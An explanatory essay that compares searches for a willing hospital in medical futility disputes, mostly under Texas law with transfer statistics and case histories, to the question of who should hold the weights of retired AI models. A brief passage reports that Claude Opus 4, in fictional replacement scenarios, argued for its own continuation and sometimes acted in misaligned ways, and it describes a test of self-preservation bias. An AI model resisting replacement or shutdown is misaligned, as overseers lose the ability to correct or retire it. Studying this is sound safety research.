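# Transfer to another provider in futility disputes and custody of retired model weights

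## Futility disputes, model retirement and why transfer comes up

In a futility dispute, clinicians judge life-sustaining treatment inappropriate, but the patient or family wants it to continue. Life-sustaining treatment, such as mechanical ventilation or dialysis, is treatment without which clinicians expect the patient to die. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri (2016), in *Medical futility and its challenges*, date the concept of medical futility to the late 1980s, when machines could already keep alive many patients whom doctors had no hope of curing. A recurring remedy in the laws, hospital policies and professional codes developed since then is to look for another provider willing to continue treatment.

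A similar question has come up more recently about artificial intelligence. Companies withdraw their older models from public use, but some users and researchers want particular models kept. A few people have proposed that someone other than the developer should take over a withdrawn model.

### A typical dispute

Ruben Betancourt was seventy-three when he entered Trinitas Hospital in Elizabeth, New Jersey, in January 2008 for surgery on a tumor of the thymus gland. The operation went well, but during his recovery the tube that supplied him with oxygen came loose, and the resulting brain damage left him in a persistent vegetative state. He spent time in other facilities and returned to Trinitas that July with failing kidneys. From then on he depended on a ventilator, a feeding tube and dialysis three times a week, and he developed pressure sores that reached the bone. His doctors concluded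 that further treatment was futile and violated the standard of care. They wanted to stop dialysis and enter a do-not-resuscitate order, but his daughter refused.

*Dispute Resolution Mechanisms for Intractable Medical Futility Disputes*, by the law professor Pope (2013), opens with this case, which is typical of the disputes it describes. The patient is usually in intensive care and can no longer make decisions, so a surrogate makes medical decisions for them. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows that, what is best for the patient. Betancourt had left no written instructions.

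His daughter sued, and a judge appointed her his guardian and ordered the hospital to keep treating him. According to the court opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Requesting Futile Treatment*, attempts to place him in another facility "proved fruitless". He died at Trinitas in May 2009, and the appeal court dismissed the hospital's appeal as moot, so the case never settled whether the doctors could have stopped treatment.

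Pope estimates that talking, mediation and second opinions produce agreement in about 95% of futility disputes. The remaining 5% is still a substantial number. He roughly estimates it at 600 disputes a year, assuming one dispute a month at each of a thousand large American hospitals, or 12,000 a year in total.

The disagreement can be about values rather than medical facts. In a Louisiana case that Open Casebook also reprints, the doctor agreed that dialysis and a ventilator could keep Sonya Causey, a comatose woman of thirty-one, alive for another two years. He put her chance of regaining consciousness at 1% to 5% and thought treatment had no benefit given those odds. Her family still wanted it, and the court called the dispute "a conflict over values".

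Definitions of futility run into the same difficulty. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into two kinds. Quantitative definitions count treatment as futile when the probability or size of the benefit is too low, and qualitative definitions when the life it would preserve is of too poor a quality. Both require someone to decide how low is too low, and a patient who will otherwise certainly die may reasonably accept a very small chance of success. The evidence can also be circular, because if doctors withdraw treatment whenever they expect death, the patients die, and their deaths then appear in the statistics as evidence that the prognosis was right.

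For reasons like these, several medical societies recommend in a joint statement the term "potentially inappropriate" for treatment that might do what the family wants but that clinicians think they should not give. Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* summarizes the statement. "Futility dispute" remains the common name for the conflict, but using it doesn't imply that the clinicians are right.

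### Why transfer appeals to both sides

Clinicians in this position do not want to give treatment against their professional judgment, but they also do not want to stop it without consent. Pope points out that a transfer satisfies both aims, because the patient moves to a doctor or hospital willing to provide what the surrogate asks for. He describes replacing the surrogate as the reverse approach, in which the hospital finds a new decision-maker who agrees with the clinicians rather than new clinicians who agree with the decision-maker.

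A transfer also means that no committee or judge has to decide whose view of a worthwhile life is correct. That is a considerable advantage if, as the Louisiana court thought, medical science cannot answer that question.

Professional guidance treats transfer as a late step, after negotiation and ethics review have failed. The American Medical Association's *Medically ineffective interventions*, an opinion in its code of ethics, tells physicians to seek a doctor or institution willing to provide the treatment, and says they have no ethical obligation to offer it if transfer is not possible. *When a Surrogate Decision-Maker Wants Medically Futile Treatment* (Wiesen, Donatelli and colleagues, 2021) gives similar advice about a hypothetical 92-year-old patient whose son insists on intensive care.

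The search for another provider gives the family a way to continue treatment, but under the American Medical Association's rule, a failed search ends the doctor's ethical duty to continue. State laws differ. Minnesota requires a provider who objects to the instructions of a patient's chosen agent to take all reasonable steps to continue treatment until the patient is transferred. Texas sets a deadline, after which the hospital may stop treatment.

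Transfer can resolve a clinician's objection to taking part in a treatment, but not an objection made on the patient's behalf. Betancourt's doctors thought it inhumane to keep him alive artificially. If they were right, moving him to a willing hospital would have relieved them without helping him. Transfer also helps little when the real problem is money, because another hospital would have to be willing to bear the cost. Prince and colleagues note that doctors sometimes tell families a treatment is futile when the main reason for refusing it is its expense.

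### Weights, and what retirement does to them

When an AI model is retired, cost is usually the stated reason from the start. Knowing what a model physically is helps explain that cost.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with the software that runs them, make up the trained system. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. Afterwards they can stay fixed. When a user sends a request, the software uses the weights in a long series of calculations on the text to produce a reply. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that the median downloadable model in language-processing research has about 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that makes a file of about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The leading commercial models are generally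 much larger, but they are also stored as files.

A model can be in one of three states. Its developer may be *serving* it, which means keeping it loaded on computers so that people can use it. Its weights may be in storage with nobody running them. Or the developer may have deleted every copy, which makes the loss permanent, since a new training run would be expensive and would probably not produce the same weights. *Retirement* is the end of general public access. A retired model is no longer served, but its weights may be either stored or deleted. *Preservation* means keeping the weights intact, whether or not anyone runs them.

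From the outside, storage and deletion look the same. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, describes what happens to software built on a commercial model: on the shutdown date every request fails, and the customer can't keep an old copy as one could with an ordinary software library, because the developer never handed the weights over. (The word "deprecation", which also turns up in this literature, often refers only to the advance announcement.)

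Retirement can also be partial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary use in ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. But its developer documentation still listed a November 2024 version as the latest fixed one, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

Providers often retire models. By Kim's account, Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model, including the later 3.5 and 3.7 versions, between October 2025 and April 2026; Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash family in June 2026; and OpenAI scheduled a group of older models, including GPT-4, to shut down on a single day in October 2026. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) attributes retirement to the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available, which grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing the weights is far cheaper, and Anthropic has promised to keep those of its publicly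 released models for at least as long as the company exists.

### Why people object

The most visible objection comes from users who are attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after protests. It removed the model for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them by theme and argument. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing its removal, 37% appealed to trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate substitute.

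These figures describe a committed group. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten each, and everyone in the sample had chosen to use the campaign's hashtag, so we can't use these figures to estimate what share of ChatGPT's users minded.

Software developers look rather different. Kim examined public code changes in which applications moved off retired models, and estimates that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Many of these developers were caught out, in other words. But among those who named a new model only about 8% went to a different company, and most of the fixes were tiny: a typical simple application needed changes to two files. For them the successor model seems to have been good enough. The exception was applications built on a fine-tuned model, one that the customer had trained further for a special purpose. There the typical repair ran to nearly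 700 added lines, because the extra training did not carry over. (Applications whose owners simply gave up would not appear in this sample.)

Model retirement also prevents researchers from repeating experiments. Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, about a third of these relied on at least one model that its developer had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used was gone, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service. This is a strong case for preserving weights, but doing so would not make every experiment repeatable. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so readers often would not know which archived model to use.

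Model retirement also raises a safety concern. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in fictional test scenarios, it argued for its continued existence. It strongly favored ethical means, but when the scenario left no other option, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Other researchers have built tests for the same tendency. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts in which a model is told that its operator may shut it down and is asked whether the operator should. The question appears in opposite forms, presumably so that a habit of agreeing is not mistaken for self-preservation.

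Anthropic thinks a model may be less inclined to resist a retirement that is less final. That is plausible, but its announcement reports no test of whether a promise to keep the weights changes a model's behavior. Anthropic also relies on training models to respond differently to such situations.

The last objection, which Anthropic itself describes as the most speculative, is that models might have morally significant experiences or preferences that retirement could affect. Nobody knows whether they do. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that skeptics think these systems have no more capacity for welfare than a spreadsheet, and compares Anthropic's caution to that of people who avoid eating fish because they are unsure whether fish can be harmed. The article also raises the question of what the name "Claude" refers to. Storage might protect much of what matters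 if the weights themselves have interests, but it would do little if the interests belong to a single running conversation. The case for preserving models does not depend on settling this, since the interests of users and researchers are enough to raise the question of who should hold the weights.

### The analogy and its breaks

In both futility disputes and model retirement, the party sustaining something wants to stop, somebody else wants it to continue, and a third party might take over. Neither Pope nor Anthropic draws this analogy. It is useful for the practical questions it suggests, and it does not require a model to be a patient in any moral sense. It fails in an important respect, because people can copy a model, store it without decay and restart it, none of which is possible with a patient.

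When no other hospital would take Betancourt, the only choices left were treatment his doctors opposed and an irreversible death. By contrast, if nobody will run a retired model this year, its weights can stay in storage and someone can ask again in ten years, provided the means of running them also survive. A developer can also give another party a copy of the weights and keep the original, although each additional copy is another that someone could steal.

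The comparison also fails on who can speak for the patient or the model. A court had appointed Betancourt's daughter to decide for her father, and she had a duty to choose as he would have chosen. Nobody holds that position for a model, and the people who campaigned for GPT-4o had no authority to speak on its behalf.

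## How a receiving hospital is sought and how often one is found

For the Commonwealth of Virginia's *2016 Annual Report* (2016), legislative staff compared state laws and found that 46 states required a doctor who refused disputed treatment to try to transfer the patient to someone who would give it. Twenty-five explicitly required treatment to continue during the search. Only four specified what would happen if nobody took the patient. Three of them let the doctor stop treatment, and one required it to continue.

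Texas is one of the states that let doctors stop disputed treatment, and researchers have counted outcomes there more often than anywhere else. Its Advance Directives Act of 1999 specifies who must search for a receiving hospital and for how long.

### The search in Texas

The process begins when the attending physician refuses to follow a treatment decision made for a patient who cannot make or communicate one. A hospital ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal while treatment continues. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) requires the hospital to give the surrogate at least seven days' written notice of the committee's meeting. The notice identifies the staff who will oversee the search for another provider and comes with the state's list of possible providers.

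The attending physician must make "a reasonable effort" to find a willing doctor, and the hospital's staff must help. They can look for another doctor or unit in the same hospital, or for another facility. The procedure sets no minimum number of places to contact. In two publicized cases involving infants, hospitals reported contacting thirty and forty others without success. Pope (2016) thinks a colleague in the same hospital is unlikely to accept the patient once the committee has sided with the attending physician (*Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms*). The surrogate can search at the same time, and the patient is responsible for the cost of the move.

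The list of possible providers is a state registry. Providers and referral groups, inside or outside Texas, join it voluntarily to signal that they may accept a patient or help find someone who will. Joining does not commit them to take anyone. By Pope's count, in December 2016 the registry listed only three health care providers, along with four law firms and two advocacy groups.

Until September 2023 the search lasted ten days from when the surrogate received the committee's written decision. The legislature then extended this to 25 days and required the physician to begin searching after sending notice of the committee's meeting, rather than after the committee has ruled. Counting the seven days' notice, there are now normally at least 32 days to find a place.

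If a facility refuses a patient, the 2023 changes also require the hospital to ask whether it would be more likely to accept the patient after a tracheostomy (an opening made in the windpipe) or the insertion of a feeding tube through the wall of the abdomen. If the facility says yes, the surrogate consents and the operation is medically acceptable, the hospital must generally perform it if it can. The 25 days then start only after the operation. The changes also require the committee's written decision to list the facilities contacted before the meeting and any reasons they gave for refusing.

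The surrogate is now also entitled to the patient's medical record for the current stay, which addresses an old complaint. *Bills challenge limits for terminal patients* (Ramshaw, 2007), a newspaper report on an earlier attempt to change the law, quotes critics who said that getting records released could by itself take ten days, the entire time allowed.

Once the 25 days have begun, only a court can extend them. The surrogate has to show a reasonable expectation of finding a willing provider if given more time. The test is awkward for a family with no leads, which needs some prospect of a transfer to get more time to look for one. Pope found several cases in which families won temporary court orders and many in which judges refused an extension.

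After the deadline, the hospital may stop life-sustaining treatment, but it must continue pain relief and, with some exceptions, artificial nutrition and hydration. If the patient returns to the same hospital within six months of the committee's decision and has not improved, two doctors can document this and skip most of the process, including a new search.

Virginia allows 14 days for the search, during which the hospital must continue treatment and give prompt access to medical records, according to the statute reproduced by LegalFix. Since a 2018 amendment, quoted in UNLV's *Futility*, a Virginia doctor may stop treatment if the search fails, subject to court review. California sets no number of days. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Medically Ineffective Intervention*, a model hospital policy, the state requires the provider to immediately make all reasonable efforts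 to help with a transfer and to continue care until the patient moves or a transfer appears impossible.

### What researchers counted

Texas did not require hospitals to report the outcomes of these disputes until 2023. Pope compiles most of the figures for earlier years, which come from surveys and hospitals' reviews of their own cases.

The largest survey is by Smith and colleagues, published in 2007. In 2004 they mailed a questionnaire to 409 members of the Texas Hospital Association and received 197 usable replies. Only 58 of those hospitals had used the procedure to review a patient's case, and 40 supplied usable case numbers. Those 40 reported 256 cases between 1999 and 2004, of which 30, or about 12%, ended in a transfer to another facility. The hospitals that reviewed cases tended to be urban and non-teaching, with more than 150 beds, according to the study's conclusion as quoted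 in *Report on Texas Futile Care Law Shows Danger of Duty to Die*, a First Things opinion post opposing the law.

Pope also reports that in 71 cases the family agreed to stop treatment, in 78 the patient died before the ten days ran out, and in eight the patient improved enough for doctors to reconsider. Another 78 patients were still alive after the deadline. These figures and the transfers add up to 265, nine more than the number of cases, so either some patients appear twice or one of the numbers is wrong. The discrepancy hardly affects the transfer rate, which would be 11% if there were 265 cases. Hospitals stopped treatment for 33 of the 78 patients who outlived the deadline but continued it for 45, although they no longer had to. In this survey, more patients kept receiving treatment at the original hospital after the deadline than moved to a new one.

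A second data set comes from Robert Fine, a doctor at Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas who helped write the Texas law. He collected five years of records from eleven hospitals and two years from another five, which together contained 974 futility cases. In 65 cases, the family still disagreed after the committee had ruled and received a formal letter starting the ten-day period. Hospitals withdrew treatment in 27 of these, and 22 patients died while awaiting transfer.

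Pope adds that eleven patients in Fine's data moved, which would be 17% of those whose families received letters. This number is less certain than the others because Pope attributes it to Ramshaw's article, but the copy reposted on a Texas politician's website gives only the numbers of letters and withdrawals. Eleven is arithmetically possible and would leave five of the 65 cases unexplained.

The Texas Hospital Association surveyed its members again in 2012. The 202 hospitals that answered had used the procedure 30 times since 2007, and six of those patients (20%) moved to another provider. Ten died during the waiting period, and four continued to receive treatment after it. Pope estimates from this survey that Texas hospitals withdraw treatment about five times a year. That estimate would fit if the remaining ten cases were withdrawals.

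Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital, reviewed its 34 cases from 2000 to 2013 and found four transfers, again about 12%. The committee had agreed with the doctors in 30 cases. The hospital stopped treatment in 15 of these, seven patients died during the ten days, and three families consented. Baylor had only five formal cases in its first sixteen months under the law, and no transfers. Three families agreed after reading the committee's report, and two patients died during the wait.

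Reported transfer rates outside Texas are lower. Pope cites a 2016 staff study by Andrew Mitchell for Virginia's Joint Commission on Health Care, in which 44 hospitals had sent 274 futility cases to their ethics committees in a year. Only 2% of conflicts ended in a transfer, while 36% ended when the patient died.

The commission ran a separate survey the following year, which the Commonwealth of Virginia's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) describes. It covered 66 of the state's 73 general acute care hospitals. Hospital systems that had a formal process for intractable disputes reported just over 40 cases in twelve months. The two sides reached agreement in 38% of them, the patient died in 27%, and the hospital withheld or withdrew treatment over the family's objections in 5%. Transfer again accounted for 2%, which in a group this small means one patient. (The outcomes listed cover less than three-quarters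 of the cases.)

### Which cases to count

The transfer rate in Fine's sixteen hospitals depends heavily on the denominator. The eleven reported transfers are about 1% of all 974 futility cases. This is roughly how often a disagreement led to a transfer after a formal ruling, though some families may have arranged a move earlier. The rate is 17% among the 65 families who received a letter, and 26% if we also exclude the 22 patients who died while waiting.

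The last column below makes the same adjustment for the other data sets, excluding patients who died during the process and families who agreed to stop, where a study reported them.

| Data set | Cases | Transfers | Share of all cases | Share without deaths and agreements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smith and colleagues, 1999–2004 | 256 | 30 | 12% | 28% |
| Fine's sixteen hospitals, formal letters | 65 | 11 | 17% | 26% |
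| Texas Hospital Association, 2007–2012 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 30% |
| Memorial Hermann, 2000–2013 | 34 | 4 | 12% | 17% |
| Virginia, 2017 survey | just over 40 | 1 | 2% | about 6% |

The figures in the fourth column are more relevant to a family that has just received the committee's decision. Between one in eight and one in five Texas cases ended in a transfer. The last column is more relevant to a family that refuses to accept the decision and whose relative survives the wait, though most searches in Texas failed even in those cases.

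The last column is also the less reliable of the two, because it excludes patients based on what happened to them later. If a patient died on the fourth day of searching, nobody knows whether a hospital would have accepted them on the eighth. Counting that death as a failed search ignores that the search was cut short. Leaving it out assumes the patient had the same chance of a place as those who lived longer, but very unstable patients may well be harder to move. Transfers per day of searching would be a better measure, but none of these studies reports it.

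### How far to trust the numbers

The samples are too small to support fine comparisons. The association found six transfers in 30 cases, or 20%, but chance alone could produce that result if the true rate were anywhere from about 10% to 37%. The result is therefore no evidence that transfers became easier after Smith and colleagues found 12%. Pooling the Texas studies would not help much, because they cover overlapping years and probably some of the same patients.

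The hospitals also reported the figures themselves. More than half of those Smith and colleagues approached sent back nothing usable, and 18 of the 58 that had used the procedure gave no usable case count. Fine was defending a law he had helped to write when he described his results to Ramshaw. His figures may still be right, but outsiders had no official record to check them against.

The association's later survey looks especially doubtful. Pope lists it among unpublished studies that may be neither valid nor reliable, and questions whether the association's members represent all Texas hospitals. Memorial Hermann alone averaged 2.4 cases a year, which over six years would be almost half of the 30 cases the association found among 202 hospitals. The association's annual counts also varied widely, with two cases in 2009, one in 2010 and 21 in 2011. If hospitals forgot cases, they may have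 been more likely to remember the unusual ones, and the effect on the transfer rate is hard to judge.

Many families agree to stop treatment before anyone searches for another provider. At Baylor, 29 of the first 36 futility cases under the law ended promptly with the family's agreement. Some of these families may have been persuaded, or relieved that someone else had taken on the decision. Pope argues that others agree reluctantly because they know the hospital can eventually stop treatment without their agreement, which he calls the law's "shadow effect". Nobody looked for another provider for these families, so we can't tell from the formal cases how many could have found one.

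Virginia's lower rate is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Both surveys come from before the 2018 amendment, when state law did not yet say what a doctor could do after a failed search. A Virginia family therefore had less reason than a Texas family to arrange a transfer within two weeks, and might have left the patient where they were and kept refusing.

All the Texas figures also date from when the limit was ten days. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that helps families arrange transfers, told legislators in 2007 that it could find places, but not within ten days. If that is right, the longer search period should have raised the success rate. None of the studies described above can test this, but the state's own figures eventually could.

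### The state's reports since 2023

The 2023 amendments require a hospital to report to the state within 180 days of notifying a surrogate about a committee review (FindLaw, 2024). The hospital must report whether the patient moved to another doctor in the same hospital, moved to a different facility, went home, or died while receiving life-sustaining treatment, and whether it withheld or withdrew treatment after the deadline. The state must publish totals by April 1 each year, including transfer totals, however few reports there are. It may withhold breakdowns by age, sex, race and insurance when there are fewer than ten reports.

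The first report, Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), covers September to December 2023. The agency had received no reports from hospitals by the end of that year. This is no evidence of how many disputes there were, because even a hospital that sent a notice on September 1, the day the law took effect, had until late February 2024 to report it. The document was probably written in spring 2024. Its cover is dated April 2025, but the inside pages carry the revision date April 2024, and the text refers to new rules expected "by the end of 2024".

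The reports due in April 2025 and April 2026 should be more informative, since they cover the first two full years under the 25-day limit. They should give the numbers of notices sent and patients transferred, which are enough to calculate a statewide transfer rate. But hospitals do not have to report how many facilities they contacted or how long a transferred patient lived, and the reports have no category for families who agreed to stop treatment.

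## Why hospitals refuse and what a failed search shows

Most searches for a receiving hospital fail, and people often take the failure as a sign that the doctors were right. In *How Seeking Transfer Often Fails to Help Define Medically Inappropriate Treatment*, White and Pope (2024) explain that if no hospital will accept the patient, the family is probably asking for something outside accepted medical practice. They consider the transfer option ethically important for this reason, but think serious shortcomings in how Texas and many other states carry it out undermine its usefulness.

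How much a failed search shows depends on why the hospitals refused. Hospitals that examined the case and thought the treatment wrong support the original doctors' judgment, but those that had no bed or doubted that anyone would pay have expressed no view about the treatment.

### Three searches in which every hospital refused

Sun Hudson was born in Houston in September 2004 with thanatophoric dysplasia, a fatal genetic condition in which the chest stays too narrow for the child to breathe. Texas Children's Hospital put him on a ventilator. His doctors and the hospital's bioethics committee later concluded that treatment should stop, but his mother disagreed. The hospital reported contacting about forty other neonatal units, none of which would take him. *Medical Futility* (Truog, 2009) recounts that on March 14, 2005, a judge found that no other provider was willing to take Sun and allowed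 the hospital to withdraw treatment, and that he died the next day.

Emilio Gonzales had Leigh's disease, which progressively destroys the brain. He was sixteen months old when his mother went to court in March 2007 to stop Children's Hospital of Austin from ending treatment. The hospital had asked about thirty other hospitals to take him, and none agreed. He died that May, before the judge could hold a hearing on her challenge to the Texas law.

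The search for another provider for Tinslee Lewis (T.L. in the court papers) is more fully documented. She was born prematurely in February 2019 with a severe heart defect and also developed chronic lung disease. Surgeons at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth operated on her several times. After a crisis that July, she needed a ventilator continuously, and her doctors kept her deeply sedated. They believed she was suffering and had no prospect of recovery, but her mother accepted neither point.

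In *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, the majority opinion of a Texas appeal court, Birdwell describes how Cook Children's then approached Boston Children's Hospital and Texas Children's at the mother's request. It sent them heart scans, catheter data, laboratory results and summaries of the operations, and its doctors were available to discuss the case by phone. Both hospitals agreed that no further surgery could relieve the child's suffering, and declined to take her. A children's hospital in Dallas declined in late October for much the same reasons.

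The ethics committee met on October 30 and unanimously backed the doctors. The mother received its letter late the next evening, a Thursday. It guaranteed treatment only until Sunday, November 10, which left six business days. She gave the staff a long list of hospitals, and they began contacting them. A few considered accepting the child, and some asked for more tests, which Cook Children's carried out, but none accepted her.

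Cook Children's Medical Center's *Petition for Review* (2020), its appeal to the Texas Supreme Court, adds that its doctors contacted the country's top cardiac children's hospitals and that Boston reviewed the records a second time and refused again. The petition and the opinion give different dates for the start of the search. The hospital says its doctors first approached other hospitals in July 2019 and that the mother then asked them to stop looking. Birdwell says the search began in late September or early October. There was also some dispute about how final the refusals were, because two volunteers helping the mother testified that some hospitals might still be considering the case.

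### Reasons on record and reasons inferred

Hospitals in Boston, Houston and Dallas said they refused Lewis because they had no operation that would help her. This is the best-documented reason for refusal, and it supports Cook Children's against her mother's belief that a drug or surgery might still cure her. But it is a narrower judgment than the committee's, because a specialist heart hospital might well decline a child it can't operate on even if it sees nothing wrong with keeping her on a ventilator.

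The records for the other two children are less detailed. The judge in Hudson's case had to decide whether to allow more time, which depended on whether a willing hospital was likely to appear. The judge could assess that without knowing why forty hospitals had declined.

Critics of the Texas law suspect that hospitals defer to one another's committees. First Things' *Texas Futile Care Law Bill Fails*, an opinion post from 2007, says Texas hospitals appeared to do this but gives no data. In the Lewis case, the three named hospitals all declined before the Cook Children's committee had met, which counts against this explanation for them. They may still have been influenced by the opinion of Lewis's doctors. The hospitals that refused in November could also have known about the committee's decision.

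Truog suggests that the conflict itself puts hospitals off, and writes that they are very reluctant to accept cases "already engulfed in anger and conflict". He was then an intensive care doctor at Boston Children's, so he was well placed to know, though he gives no figures.

A receiving hospital might also worry that it could not stop treatment if it later changed its mind. Pope notes that doctors without the legal immunity Texas offers generally keep treating when a family won't consent to stopping. Truog helped write a policy at Boston Children's that allows doctors to stop treatment after a long process, and he reports that by 2009 no case had gone that far. If Boston Children's had accepted Lewis and later come to agree with Cook Children's, it might have had to go on treating her for a long time. This is an inference, and Boston Children's gave a different reason for refusing.

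Cost and insurance are also inferred reasons. Birdwell does not report them, but a hospital that refused on financial grounds would have little incentive to say so. Truog cites a study of more than 4,000 critically ill patients, of whom 115 had a predicted chance of less than 1% of surviving two months. Stopping their treatment immediately would have saved $1.2 million, most of it from twelve patients. Truog concludes that refusing futile treatment saves little money overall, but a single transfer could still be expensive for the hospital that accepts it. Most of the 115 died within five days, while a patient who lives long enough for anyone to search for a place is more likely to resemble the twelve, whose treatment accounted for over $50,000 each on average, at the prices of the time.

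A shortage of beds or specialists could explain some refusals, but there is no direct evidence of one in these three cases, and Boston and Houston had heart specialists.

The danger of moving the patient is easier to establish. Changing Lewis's diaper or turning her in bed could make her oxygen level plummet, and staff then had to pump air into her lungs by hand. A journey by ambulance or air would have been risky. Still, her doctors evidently did not rule out a move, since they had promised to help with a transfer on either weekend of the ten-day period. The three named hospitals gave other reasons for refusing.

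Sometimes the obstacle is a decision by the hospital trying to transfer the patient. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, reports a family's complaint about a North Texas hospital treating their month-old daughter, Wren. She needed a tracheostomy and a feeding tube before she could be transferred, and the family said the hospital refused to provide them. The report gives only the family's account. The 2023 changes to Texas law were meant to deal with such cases, but they require the operation only if it is medically acceptable. Doctors who think further treatment would harm a patient may object to the surgery for the same reason.

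The shortage of time for searches is well documented, but it is less clear whether it causes them to fail. *Medical Futility and Disability Bias* (2019), a report by the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, warns that finding another provider may be "exceedingly difficult" and criticizes the time limits then in force, ten days in Texas and 14 in Virginia. A relative of Lewis told KFF Health News that the Texas deadline "literally puts an expiration date on human life".

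In all three cases, though, the families had much longer than ten days. According to Pope, Hudson's original deadline was November 29, 2004, so the hospital's one-week extension and the lawsuit gave his mother another fifteen weeks. Gonzales's mother had about two extra months. Nine months after Lewis's deadline, Cook Children's was still reporting that no hospital would take her. The extra time did not lead to a transfer for any of them, but it might have for patients whose families never went to court, or whose conditions more hospitals could manage.

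### When doctors accept patients they expect to die

Hospitals sometimes accept transfers of patients who are likely to die. For *Obligated To Say “Yes”*, Stefanko, Trenga-Schein and colleagues (2026) interviewed sixteen emergency physicians, all working mainly in Oregon, about transfers of patients with injuries or illnesses they would probably not survive. Eight decided whether to accept such patients at a large referral center, and the other eight sent patients there from community hospitals. The researchers emailed 87 doctors and stopped inviting people once they had eight in each group. They held hour-long video interviews between February and October 2023, then sorted the answers into themes.

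The doctors said they requested and accepted these transfers almost routinely, even when both sides thought the move was unlikely to change the outcome. All eight at the referral center felt an obligation to hospitals with fewer resources. One of them said that a doctor whose request is refused will send the next patient to someone else.

Uncertainty also led doctors to accept patients. Six of the eight accepting doctors and seven of the eight referring doctors said that survival was hard to predict. It was especially hard to judge by telephone, and accepting doctors preferred to examine the patient themselves. All eight referring doctors and five of the accepting doctors said that relatives' wishes influenced the decision. Three-quarters of each group found written instructions about end-of-life care inadequate when a patient's condition suddenly changed or relatives disagreed with the instructions.

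These are doctors' accounts of their own behavior, and the researchers did not check them against records of accepted and refused calls. The participants were volunteers in one state, and all the interviewers came from the referral center. We therefore can't use the study to estimate what share of dying patients hospitals accept. But it suggests that a poor prognosis alone is not enough to make doctors refuse a transfer.

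Several differences could explain why patients in futility disputes fare worse. An emergency doctor often knows little about the patient's chances, whereas doctors in a futility dispute may have watched the patient decline for months. A referral center usually has equipment or specialists that a community hospital lacks, but another intensive care unit may have nothing new to offer a patient in a futility dispute. That patient may also stay much longer.

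In Oregon, refusing a transfer could offend a colleague who wanted help, but in a futility dispute the colleague asking for the transfer thinks the treatment should stop and may be content with a refusal. If so, one of the main pressures to accept is missing, whatever the merits of the family's request.

### The case for trusting outside refusals

Defenders of the transfer option can point out that it compensates for a weakness of hospital ethics committees: their members mostly work for the hospital. Nineteen of the 22 members who attended the meeting about Lewis worked for Cook Children's. Truog reports that the committee at Baylor, a Dallas hospital, agreed with the clinicians in 43 of 47 cases over two years, and worries that such committees can become a rubber stamp.

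Doctors at other hospitals are more independent because they have not spent months arguing with the family and have no previous decision to defend. If the first hospital's judgment were eccentric, at least some of them would probably notice.

The Lewis search probably met this ideal better than many others do. Hospitals in Boston and Houston received her test results as well as her doctors' conclusions. According to Birdwell, the attending physician gave other hospitals an objective account and let them assess her prognosis themselves. Those refusals are good evidence that more surgery would not have helped her.

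Cook Children's Medical Center made a related legal argument that it was only limiting its own services and that any other hospital remained free to treat her. On this view, a willing hospital could restore whatever the family lost when one hospital refused. The argument is more persuasive when the family has a realistic chance of finding a willing hospital.

### How much ten refusals prove

A made-up example shows how strong the evidence from refusals could be. Suppose hospitals refuse 95% of inappropriate requests and 60% of requests that are appropriate but costly. A single refusal is then about 1.58 times as likely for an inappropriate request as for an appropriate but costly one (0.95 divided by 0.60).

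If ten hospitals refuse independently, we raise this ratio to the tenth power, which gives about 99. Someone who started out undecided should then put the odds that the request is inappropriate at about 99 to 1. But if nine of the hospitals just follow the first, their refusals add no evidence, and the odds are only about 1.6 to 1, or a 61% chance.

The result also depends heavily on how often hospitals refuse appropriate requests, as the table shows. All the odds assume that hospitals refuse 95% of inappropriate requests and that the observer starts out undecided.

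| How ten hospitals decide | Appropriate requests refused | Odds favoring "inappropriate" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independently | 60% | 99 to 1 |
| Nine follow the first | 60% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Independently | 80% | 5.6 to 1 |
| Independently | 90% | 1.7 to 1 |

If hospitals turn down 90% of appropriate requests because of cost, crowding or reluctance to join a dispute, ten fully independent refusals provide little more evidence than one refusal in the original example. Refusals would be similarly weak evidence in a search for someone to run a retired AI model if most organizations would decline because of cost.

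The assumption of independence also becomes implausible when there are many refusals. Using the original percentages, the forty refusals in Hudson's case would favor "inappropriate" by about 96 million to 1, which is too much confidence to have in a contested judgment after forty phone calls.

Transfers in Texas were less common than the example suggests. If searches reached ten independent hospitals that each refused 95% of inappropriate requests, about 40% of those requests would still find a place, as would more than 99% of appropriate but costly requests. None of the Texas data sets had a transfer rate above 30%, even after excluding patients who died and families who agreed to stop treatment. Perhaps most searches reached fewer than ten hospitals, or hospitals refused nearly everyone, or the hospitals' decisions were closely linked. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is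 right, but the second and third would make a failed search less informative.

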